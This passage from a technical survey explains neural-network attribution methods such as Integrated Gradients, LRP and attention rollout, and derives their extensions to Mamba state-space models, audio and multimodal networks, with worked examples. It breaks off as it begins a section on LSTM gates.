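# Attribution methods for state-space, audio and multimodal neural networks

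## What attribution methods compute, and what differs in the newer architectures

Attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input (a pixel, a word fragment, a short stretch of sound) a number for how much it contributed to that output. Researchers developed most of the standard methods between 2013 and 2020 for two families of network. Convolutional networks slide small learned filters over an image. Transformers split text or an image into units called tokens and mix information between them through attention, a table of weights that sets how much each token draws on every other. The formulas from that period transfer only partly to many newer systems, which use a different architecture or take input other than images and text. State-space models such as Mamba use a running memory instead of an attention table, speech models take in sound,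 and multimodal models combine text with images, audio or video.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution for a network $F$ that takes $n$ input values. Given an input $x$ and a reference input $x'$ that represents absence, such as a black image, an attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to $x'$. The attribution depends on which output is being explained. For a classifier, $F$ is the score of one class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat should yield a different map for each animal. For a language model, the output is usually the score of one generated token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, distinguish this input attribution from two related methods, which trace an output to concepts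 inside the model or to similar training examples. "Attribution" can also mean naming the documents that support a system's answer, which is a separate task from all three.

### The standard formulas

Let $f(x)$ be the chosen output and $S_i$ the score of input part $i$. Occlusion replaces one part with its reference value and records the change:

$$S_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \to x'_i).$$

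In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square over photographs and monitored the output of a convolutional classifier. The method requires no access to the network's internals, but it requires a separate run for each part of the image that is covered. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) note that occluding single pixels can take hours per image, so people usually cover patches instead.

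Occlusion removes each part from an otherwise complete input. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games and assumes no particular network, averages a part's effect over all orders in which the parts could be added:

$$S_i = \sum_{U \subseteq \Omega \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|U|!\,(|\Omega|-|U|-1)!}{|\Omega|!}\,\big[v(U \cup \{i\}) - v(U)\big].$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all parts, and $v(U)$ is the output when only the parts in $U$ are present and the rest are set to their reference values. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts and therefore 10,000! orders, so in practice people sample the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that some inputs that mix actual and reference values may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

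Gradient×Input is much cheaper:

$$S_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient-times-input multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. This extends the approach used for linear models, where input $i$ with weight $w_i$ contributes exactly $w_i x_i$. The method requires only a differentiable network, though it was developed alongside convolutional image classifiers. Its weakness is saturation, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$, but the curve is flat at $x=2$, so the gradient and the score are both zero there.

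Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one:

$$S_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the saturated example this gives 1, as it should. The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. The method works on any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, and its inventors tested it on image, text and chemistry models, using 20 to 300 network calls. They also argued that the straight path is the only one that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution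 methods.

Axioms do not settle every disagreement between attribution methods. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1, 3)$ and reference $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in $f$ to $x_1$, while the Shapley value attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is somewhat subjective.

Grad-CAM works from a hidden layer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced it for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer holds a stack of small feature maps $A^k$ that still have the layout of the image. Each map gets a weight, the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ positions, and the method adds the weighted maps and discards negative values:

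$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad S = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Enlarging $S$ to the size of the image gives a coarse heatmap, because the feature maps have far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for image classifiers. If $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ its weight into unit $k$ of the next layer, and $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$, the basic rule hands each unit a share in proportion to what it sent forward:

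$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\sum_{j'} z_{j'k})}\,R_k.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming very large when the denominator is near zero. With $\epsilon = 0$, the rule is meant to satisfy conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the output score. Because LRP works layer by layer, it may give different scores to two networks that compute the same function through different arithmetic, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out. Every new kind of layer also needs its own rule.

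Attention rollout reads the weights that a transformer computes anyway. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed it for transformer encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. They average the attention matrix $W_l$ of layer $l$ over its parallel heads, mix in the identity matrix $I$ for the connection that copies each token forward unchanged, and multiply across the $L$ layers:

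$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1.$$

On a task of predicting whether a verb is singular or plural, last-layer rollout weights had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out one word at a time, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment classifier, rollout had little advantage, with correlations with the input gradients of 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout assumes that attention combines linearly from layer to layer, which it does not. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of rollout's own propagation operator, not of how the hidden states evolve.

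Rollout also returns the same map whichever class one asks about. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, fixed this for self-attention classifiers by weighting attention with gradients:

$$\bar{A}_l = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_l \odot R_l)^+\big].$$

Here $\nabla A_l$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to the attention weights, $R_l$ is their LRP relevance, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The plus sign drops negative values and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. The product across layers replaces plain rollout. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) gives a simpler version that replaces $R_l$ with the attention weights.

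### A worked example

For example, the unit $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 4 at $x = (3, 2)$, because the sum inside the ReLU is $6 - 2 = 4$. LRP assigns the output a relevance of 4 and passes it back through the active ReLU unchanged. The linear step then splits it in proportion to the terms 6 and −2, which gives $x_1$ the score $(6/4)\cdot 4 = 6$ and $x_2$ the score $(-2/4)\cdot 4 = -2$. Conservation means only that the total relevance stays the same at each step, here 4 at the output, 4 before the ReLU and $6 - 2 = 4$ at the inputs. The other methods, with zero as the reference input, compare as follows.

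| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP ($\epsilon = 0$) | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Gradient×Input | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 4 | −2 | 2 |

Occlusion gives $x_1$ a score of 4 rather than 6, because removing $x_1$ leaves −2 inside the unit and the ReLU raises this to zero. The Shapley value is 5, the average of that 4 and the 6 that $x_1$ adds when it arrives first. The example omits Grad-CAM and rollout because the unit has neither feature maps nor attention.

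Small changes can stop the scores from adding up to the output. With $\epsilon = 1$, the LRP scores shrink to 4.8 and −1.6, which add up to 3.2 instead of 4. Adding a constant of −1 inside the unit lowers the output to 3, but the Gradient×Input scores stay at 6 and −2 and still add up to 4. With the same constant, Integrated Gradients gives 4.5 and −1.5, which correctly add up to 3.

Conservation also doesn't guarantee that the scores reflect each input's effect on the output. At $x = (1, 3)$ the sum inside the unit is −1 and the output is 0. LRP, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients all give both inputs a score of zero, which satisfies conservation because the scores sum to the output. But removing $x_2$ would raise the output to 2, so occlusion gives $x_2$ a score of −2.

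### State-space models and the Mamba block

A state-space model reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a hidden state $h_t$, a short list of numbers that summarises what came before:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

$A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ how the current input is added to it, and $C_t$ how the output is computed from the state. In earlier models of this type, the three were constant over time, so the layer was a fixed linear filter, and the input at step $s$ contributed $C A^{t-s} B x_s$ to the output at step $t$.

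Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the parameters depend on the input. The model computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token, and the step size determines the decay through $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a learned constant. A large step wipes the state and admits the new token; a small one keeps the state and ignores the token. In the simplest case the recurrence reduces to

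$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t)),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which keeps $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The token $x_t$ now does two jobs. It supplies content, and it decides how much earlier content survives. A full stop that pushes $g_t$ towards 1 matters mainly for what it erases, and a score that treats $g_t$ as a constant gives it no credit for that.

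The recurrence is part of a larger block. Linear projections widen each token's vector into two branches. The first branch goes through a short convolution along the sequence, then the activation function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, then the selective recurrence. The second goes through only a SiLU and acts as a gate, multiplying the first branch's output element by element. A last projection restores the original width, and the model adds the result to the block's input.

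The gate and the selective recurrence both multiply one input-dependent signal by another, but the gate acts within a single position and moves nothing along the sequence. Gu and Dao tested them separately on copying marked tokens at irregular distances. A Mamba block with the gate but constant recurrence parameters reached 56.4% accuracy, a model with selective parameters but no gate reached 97.0%, and the full Mamba reached 99.8%. Later variants keep the scheme and simplify parts of it. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the decay in Mamba-2 as a single input-dependent number between 0 and 1.

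A Mamba layer has no attention matrix, so attention rollout can't be applied until someone derives a substitute from the recurrence. Multiplication also causes some methods to violate conservation, the requirement that attributions sum to the output. Let a gate compute $o = u \cdot v$, and treat $u$ and $v$ as the inputs. Gradient×Input assigns $uv$ to each, so the total is twice the output. Occlusion with a zero reference also gives twice the output, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value assign half the output to each factor. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) locate failures of conservation in the SiLU, the input-dependent recurrence parameters and the gate, and design their propagation rules around these three components. Transformers have the same problem because attention multiplies input-dependent weights by input-dependent values, and Chefer and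 colleagues prove that such matrix products break conservation in general.

### Sound as input

A recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. Speech models commonly use 16,000 readings a second, so ten seconds of speech gives 160,000 input values. Many models instead take a spectrogram as input, which gives the energy at each frequency in short, overlapping windows of the recording.

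All the formulas above can be applied to either waveforms or spectrograms, but the scores are harder to interpret than those for images. A waveform crosses zero hundreds of times a second, and Gradient×Input is zero at every crossing whatever the gradient, so the map shows the signal's oscillation as much as the model's behaviour. In a spectrogram, two voices add up in the same cells, so covering a rectangle removes some of both, whereas an object in a photograph hides what is behind it. Choosing a reference input is also harder. A black image can reasonably represent the absence of input, but on the logarithmic scale that most spectrograms use, 0 is a particular loudness and not silence. Spectrogram heatmaps are also harder to check by eye, because few people can name a sound from a bright patch near 2,000 hertz, while a glance at a heatmap over a photograph is enough to tell whether it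 lies on the dog.

### Models that combine modalities

Multimodal systems come in three main designs, each of which poses different problems for the standard methods. A dual encoder such as CLIP passes the image through one network and the text through another, and outputs the similarity of the two resulting vectors. No attention links words to image regions. The output is a sum of products of image and text values, so the last step raises the same problem as the gate, which is how to divide credit between values that are multiplied together. Changing the caption may therefore change the score of every image patch, even though the image encoder's computation stays the same.

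In a cross-attention model, tokens of one modality attend to tokens of the other. The weight matrix has one row per text token and one column per image token, or the reverse, so it is generally not square and rollout cannot add the identity matrix to it. Chefer and colleagues observed in 2021 that all the transformer explanation methods they knew of relied on self-attention and offered no adaptation to other forms. Their own method uses four maps, where one is enough for a text model. The four cover text to text, image to image, and each direction between the two. Some models avoid the problem by joining text and image tokens into a single sequence, which gives one large square matrix.

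Joining the tokens is also how the multimodal language model works. An encoder turns the image or sound into vectors, a learned projection maps those vectors into the space of word embeddings, and a language model reads them in line with the prompt and writes its answer token by token. The output is no longer one number. The log-probability of an answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

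and every token already written is an input to the next. Suppose the model describes a photograph as "a red double-decker bus". When one explains "bus", the word "double-decker" is among the inputs and may take most of the credit, although the model got "double-decker" from the image.

Such decoders also attend only backwards. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this biases rollout towards the earliest tokens and advised correcting for it first. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method that manipulates attention, adapted rollout to a generative image-text model and found large artefacts at the last two image patches, perhaps because of the backward-only mask. In a test of locating objects in photographs, rollout reached a mean average precision of 43.6, against 65.5 for the paper's own method. The comparison is not neutral, since the paper also made the adaptation of rollout that it tested,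 but artefacts at fixed positions are hard to interpret as evidence about the picture.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and coverage

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that are often confused when a heatmap looks good. Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. For example, they describe a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and produces convincing reasons, though nothing ties those reasons to the decision. They argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

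Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often score it by comparing explanations with highlights that people marked, or by asking people for their judgment. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so researchers measure faithfulness by proxy. Removal tests, for example, delete parts of the input in order of their scores and track how the output changes. These proxies rest on different assumptions, which is partly why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from damage done by altering the input.

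Madsen and colleagues, who train language models with explanation built in, set two useful requirements. Agreement means that the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and validity means that training prepared the model for the altered input. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square is therefore a doubtful intervention if the training data contained no such squares, even if the scores predict its effect well. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from Jacovi and Goldberg, so it makes sense to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

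A method's coverage is the set of architectures, layers and outputs for which someone has defined and implemented it. (Madsen and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of a prediction that an explanation accounts for.) Occlusion covers nearly everything, Grad-CAM needs feature maps with a spatial layout, and rollout may not cover every transformer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used rollout on a standard vision transformer but not on Swin-Tiny, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. These gaps affect comparisons between architectures. For example, Stefani and colleagues explain convolutional networks with Grad-CAM and two related methods, vision transformers with the gradient-weighted method, and Vision Mamba with MambaLRP. A difference between two of their maps may therefore come from the networks or from the attribution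 methods.

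## Derivations for state-space models: rewriting the recurrence as token-to-token weights

A Mamba layer has no attention matrix, but one can be derived from it because the recurrence is linear in the token values once the input has fixed the recurrence parameters. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived this matrix in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* and used it to build what they believe are the first explanation methods for Mamba.

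### Unrolling the recurrence

Consider a single channel, meaning one number from each token's vector, followed along the sequence. The state starts at zero, so after the first token it is $h_1 = B_1x_1$, and after the second it is $h_2 = A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2$. Each further step multiplies everything already in the state by the new decay and adds the new token. The output at position $i$ is therefore

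$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i\,(A_iA_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j,$$

where $B_j$ already includes the step size $\Delta_j$. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ multiplies how strongly token $j$ entered the state, how much of it survived each later step, and how strongly position $i$ reads the state. Tokens after $i$ have weight zero, as in a transformer that attends only backwards. Ali and colleagues call the matrix of these weights hidden attention, and later papers often call it implicit attention.

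For example, take three tokens with $A_2 = 0.5$, $A_3 = 0.8$, $B = (1, 1, 0.5)$ and $C_3 = 2$. The third row of the matrix is

$$\alpha_{31} = 2\cdot 0.8\cdot 0.5\cdot 1 = 0.8, \quad \alpha_{32} = 2\cdot 0.8\cdot 1 = 1.6, \quad \alpha_{33} = 2\cdot 0.5 = 1.0.$$

If the token values are $x = (5, 1, -1)$, the three tokens contribute 4, 1.6 and −1, so the output is 4.6. Running the recurrence step by step gives states of 5, 3.5 and 2.3, and doubling the last state also gives 4.6.

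These weights add up to 3.4, whereas softmax, the normalising step in transformer attention, makes each row add up to 1. They can also be negative, because nothing constrains the signs of $B$ and $C$. Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani (2025), in *Differential Mamba*, note that the layer's outputs are unnormalised and unbounded for the same reason. A weight of 1.6 is therefore not a proportion and can't be compared directly with a weight from another layer.

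The other difference from ordinary attention is the decay term. Since $A_k = \exp(\Delta_k A)$, the product of decays equals $\exp\big(A\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_k\big)$, with $A$ negative. (One line of the paper prints $A$ outside the exponential, which doesn't follow from the previous line.) In Mamba, every token between two others can therefore weaken their connection, whereas in a transformer the score between two tokens, before normalisation, depends only on those two. Ali and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting the current run of ones in a string of zeros and ones. One simplified Mamba channel can do this, because a zero resets the count, but they prove that a single attention head can't.

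In a real layer the state has $N$ coordinates that do not interact, so $\alpha_{ij}$ is a sum of $N$ products of this kind. All channels share the $B$ and $C$ projections, but each has its own $A$ and step size, and therefore its own matrix of weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Vision Mamba-Tiny, an image classifier, has 384 channels per layer, while the comparable transformer DeiT-Tiny has 3 attention heads. Pitorro and Treviso (2025) point out in *LATIM* that a Mamba language model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of width 1,024, which produce far too many matrices for anyone to inspect.

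Memory is also a problem, because the full matrix grows with the square of the sequence length. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for video classifiers by computing only one row. These classifiers scan the video in both directions and classify from an extra class token, which comes last in the backward scan. The state at that token has accumulated the whole clip, so the token's row is enough to divide the state among the video tokens.

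### From matrices to heatmaps

To get one map per image, Ali and colleagues average the matrices of layer $l$ over its channels $d$ and then apply a version of attention rollout:

$$\hat{\alpha}_l = I + \mathbb{E}_d\big[\alpha^{l,d}\big], \qquad \rho = \prod_l \hat{\alpha}_l.$$

The heatmap is the class token's row of $\rho$, laid out on the grid of image patches and enlarged. For models that scan in both directions, the matrices for the two directions are added first. Positive and negative weights in different channels can cancel in the average. Later papers use the name Mamba-Attention for maps made from these matrices without gradients, and Pitorro and Treviso use it for the map of a single layer. In *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, Shirali and Narasimhan (2025) use hidden attention to show which parts of a protein surface influence a docking score. They average the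 maps over layers instead of multiplying them.

Mamba-Attribution adapts the gradient-weighted method of Chefer and colleagues, so that the map depends on the class. It replaces the identity-plus-average above with

$$\hat{\beta}_l = I + \Big(\mathbb{E}_d\big[\nabla y^{l,d}\big]\odot\mathbb{E}_d\big[\alpha^{l,d}\big]\Big)^{+}.$$

Here $\nabla y^{l,d}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the block's output in channel $d$. The original method used the gradient with respect to the attention weights, but Ali and colleagues changed this so that the gradient would also reflect the gate. They also replaced LRP relevance with the raw weights because the resulting maps looked better in their experiments.

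Both changes lose information. The derivative of the score with respect to a single weight $\alpha_{ij}$ includes the value of the source token, $x_j$, as a factor, but the gradient with respect to the block's output does not. Averaging over channels before multiplying also discards which weight belongs with which gradient. If two channels have weights 1 and −1 and gradients 1 and −1, each product is 1, but both averages are zero, so the connection disappears from the map.

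Position affects these maps too. When Ali and colleagues averaged them over a whole test set, patches near the class token had more influence, whether the token was in the middle of the sequence or at one end. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) measured hidden attention in the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B and found that the first token's score rose with depth and exceeded that of every other position. Transformers show the same pattern, known as an attention sink. A high score for the first word or a central patch is therefore weak evidence about one particular input. To correct their frame-level scores for position, Trędowicz and colleagues calculate how much could reach the class token from each frame regardless of its content, then divide the frame's score by the square root of that amount.

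### Folding in the rest of the block

The matrix $\alpha$ describes only the recurrence. It leaves out the gate, and the values $x_j$ that it multiplies are the output of the block's convolution and SiLU, not the original tokens. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) includes the gate, convolution and SiLU by writing each as a matrix.

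The convolution is already linear, so it becomes a matrix $M$ whose rows contain shifted copies of the filter. The activation $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) = \sigma(u)\,u$ becomes a diagonal matrix $Z$ that holds the values $\sigma(u)$, and the gate becomes a diagonal matrix $W'$ that holds its values. Leaving out biases and the linear projections that act within a single token, the block is

$$y = Hx, \qquad H = W'\alpha ZM.$$

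Suppose, in the three-token example, that the filter adds half of the previous token to the current one, that the SiLU factors are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.6, and that the gate at the third position is 0.5. The SiLU factors turn the row (0.8, 1.6, 1.0) into (0.6, 1.2, 0.6). The convolution then adds half of each token's weight to the preceding token's weight, which gives (1.2, 1.5, 0.6), and the gate halves everything to (0.6, 0.75, 0.3). Token 3 ranks above token 1 in $\alpha$ but last in $H$. The gate scales the whole row, so it cannot change the order by itself, but it matters when averaging over channels because a channel with a nearly closed gate contributes little.

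Wolf and colleagues tested the components by dropping them from the matrix without changing the model. They made heatmaps for a small Vision Mamba and measured their overlap with annotated object outlines. The full matrix scored 62.5%. The score was 62.4% without the SiLU factor, 55.8% without the gate, 50.6% without the convolution, and 53.2% with the recurrence alone. The components evidently depend on one another, since adding the gate and the SiLU without the convolution made the maps worse than adding nothing. Overlap measures whether a map lies on the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, but the full matrix also did better in the paper's removal tests.

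Work on small trained models gives a mechanical reason why the convolution matters so much. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines a task in which the model reads key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key. The convolution copied values in place but shifted keys by one position, so the recurrence received each key and its value in the same step. A map of the recurrence alone would put the key's influence on the wrong token. Trędowicz and colleagues found the same shift in video and correct it by redistributing each block's scores along the filter, within the same frame.

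The same recipe applies to other models that replace all or part of attention with a gated recurrence. Wolf and colleagues apply it to Mamba-2, Griffin, RWKV, RetNet and HGRN. In the table, $a$ and $f$ are input-dependent decays and $g_j$ is the gate on incoming tokens. For RWKV, $k_j$ is a score computed from the token, $w$ is a learned decay rate and $S_i$ is the sum that makes the row add up to 1.

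| Model | Weight of token $j$ at a later position $i$ | Included around it |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | $C_i\,(A_i\cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j$ | convolution, SiLU, gate |
| Mamba-2 | the same, with one matrix per head | convolution, SiLU, gate, normalisation |
| Griffin | $(a_i\cdots a_{j+1})\,\sqrt{1-a_j^2}\;g_j$ | convolution, gate |
| RWKV | $e^{k_j-(i-1-j)w}/S_i$ | gate |
| RetNet | retention matrix with a fixed decay per head | normalisation, gate |
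| HGRN | $(f_i\cdots f_{j+1})\,g_j$ | SiLU, gate |

The derivation handles normalisation like the gate, by computing the scaling factors for the given input and putting them in a diagonal matrix. For RWKV, it omits one step, the shift that mixes each value with the previous token.

Mamba-2's weights are the easiest to reuse, because its decay is a single number per step. Each weight therefore separates into a decay and a product of two vectors that act like a transformer's query and key. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) uses this form to choose which video tokens a model can discard, and *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) uses it in experiments that block parts of the layer's computation.

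Schneider and colleagues used both versions of the matrix to design a new layer, borrowing a transformer technique that subtracts one attention map from another to remove noise. Subtracting one recurrence from another gave a worse language model than ordinary Mamba, but subtracting one whole block from another gave a slightly better one, lowering perplexity on the WikiText-103 benchmark from 20.4 to 20.0 in the 12-layer version. Schneider and colleagues suspect that the recurrence alone is too simple to stand in for attention. This fits the case for $H$ over $\alpha$, although the experiment compared trained models and did not test any heatmap.

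### LaTIM: contributions as vectors

Both $\alpha$ and $H$ have one number per channel for each pair of tokens, and someone still has to combine the channels. Pitorro and Treviso do this by following the vectors themselves. Their method, LaTIM, splits a layer's output at position $i$ into one vector per earlier token:

$$y_i = \sum_{j\le i} T_i(x_j).$$

Splitting the output into per-token contributions is straightforward in a transformer, because attention sums the tokens' transformed vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. In Mamba, the convolution, the unrolled recurrence, the gate and the output projection are also linear once their parameters are fixed. The SiLU between the convolution and the recurrence prevents the same split, because it acts on a mixture of several tokens and $\mathrm{SiLU}(a+b)$ does not generally equal $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) + \mathrm{SiLU}(b)$. For example,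 if two tokens supply 1 and −1, their sum is 0 and so is its SiLU, but their separate SiLUs are 0.73 and −0.27, which add up to 0.46.

LaTIM therefore puts some additive function $f$ in place of the SiLU. Let $\psi_{m\leftarrow j}$ be the part of the convolution's output at position $m$ that comes from token $j$. The contribution is

$$T_i(x_j) = W_o^{\top}\Big(Z_i\odot\sum_m\big(M_{im}+\delta_{im}D\big)\,f(\psi_{m\leftarrow j})\Big).$$

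In this formula, $M_{im}$ contains the implicit attention weights of all channels. It is not the convolution matrix from the previous derivation. $D$ is a direct path around the recurrence and contributes only when $i = m$. $Z_i$ is the gate and $W_o$ is the output projection. Mamba-2 also has a normalisation step. Pitorro and Treviso hold its scaling fixed and assign its constant offset to no token.

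In the approximate version, $f$ is the SiLU applied to each part separately. This isn't additive, as the example shows, but it gave smaller errors than the first- and second-order Taylor expansions tested. The matrix $Z$ of Wolf and colleagues instead holds the sigmoid at its value for the whole sum, here 0.5. The two tokens then get 0.5 and −0.5, which correctly add up to zero. The drawback is that this method treats the sigmoid as a constant.

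The approximation error grows with depth. For a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the average difference between a layer's real output and the sum of the contributions was 0.21 in the first third of the layers, 0.45 in the middle third and 0.57 in the last. Pitorro and Treviso consider the error minimal, but these are absolute differences, which are hard to judge without knowing the typical size of the outputs.

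The exact version removes the SiLU from the model, which makes $f$ the identity and the error zero. This requires further training that gradually changes the activation from SiLU to the identity. Translation quality barely changed, with a COMET score of 83.3 against 83.4 for the original, and the maps aligned source and target words about equally well. But the exact contributions apply to the retrained model, so anyone explaining a model already in use still has only the approximation.

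LaTIM then reduces each vector to a score in one of three ways:

$$\lVert T_i(x_j)\rVert_p, \qquad \big[\lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big]_+, \qquad T_i(x_j)^{\top}U_{w(i)}R_j.$$

The first is the length of the vector. The second is ALTI, a transformer method that measures how much the contribution reduces the distance to the actual output, sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The third, ALTI-Logit, measures how far the contribution points towards the embedding $U_{w(i)}$ of the predicted word. It then uses $R_j$ to trace the result back through the earlier layers, and sums over all layers.

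The choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose two tokens contribute $(4, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, so the output is $(3, 1)$, and the predicted word has the embedding $(0, 1)$. Without tracing through earlier layers, the scores are as follows.

| Reduction | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length ($p = 2$) | 4.12 | 2.24 |
| ALTI | 1 | 0 |
| ALTI-Logit | −1 | 2 |

Token 1 contributes most of the vector but lowers the predicted word's score. Only ALTI-Logit measures contributions to a chosen output, which is attribution in the strict sense. The other two methods describe how tokens mix within a layer and are better suited to questions such as which source word a translation is based on.

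### Whether the weights explain a prediction

All of these methods are subject to a dispute carried over from transformers about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. Jain and Wallace started it with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). In Pitorro and Treviso's summary, attention weights alone can misrepresent the basis of a model's decision but are still useful in many applications, including translation. Bastings and Filippova asked in the title of a 2020 paper why anyone would use attention when saliency methods, which score the input directly, are available.

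Ali et al. and Wolf et al. both acknowledge the objection. They answer that much of the work on explaining transformers already relies on attention matrices, so Mamba should have the same tools, and that experiments can show whether the maps work. This is a stronger defence of methods built on attention than of the weights themselves. Abnar and Zuidema's results for transformers support the same distinction, since rollout clearly beat raw attention on one task but only barely on another.

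How much the objection matters for Mamba depends on the construction. In the three-token example, token 2 has the largest weight (1.6), but token 1 contributes the most (4) because its value is 5. Any map that uses $\alpha$ or $H$ directly has this weakness, and so does Mamba-Attribution, whose gradient lacks the factor $x_j$. LaTIM avoids it by multiplying the weights by the content.

A large contribution to a hidden vector may still be irrelevant to the prediction. This limitation applies to LaTIM's first two reductions, whereas Mamba-Attribution and ALTI-Logit take the class or the predicted word into account. Trędowicz and colleagues observe that their video classifier normalises the final vector before reading it, so a token that only makes the vector longer should get no credit. Projecting onto the classifier's weights still gives that token credit, and the part that should be removed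 made up 32–44% of the direction. They use an averaged gradient instead. They divide the hidden state exactly, but their class scores are only a first-order estimate because they assume that later blocks pass each contribution on unchanged.

The matrices, LaTIM (including its exact version) and READ all hold the recurrence parameters at their observed values, so they don't account for how Mamba's weights change with the input. In the example, token 2 contributes 1.6, so blanking it with the parameters fixed would lower the output from 4.6 to 3. But token 2 also sets the decay $A_2$. If blanking it raised $A_2$ from 0.5 to 1, more of token 1 would remain in the state and the output would rise to 7.

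In *MambaLIFT*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Kakati and Puhan (2026) give the step size and the other input-dependent parameters their own shares of the attribution. Their method propagates differences from a reference input back through the whole network. They warn, however, that scores which add up exactly do not predict the effect of changing a component.

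## Derivations for state-space models: passing relevance backwards without loss

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a rule for every operation in the Mamba block, but no attention matrix. Most of the rules come from work on older architectures, the LSTM and the transformer.

### Gates in LSTMs

An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a memory cell $c_t$ along the sequence:

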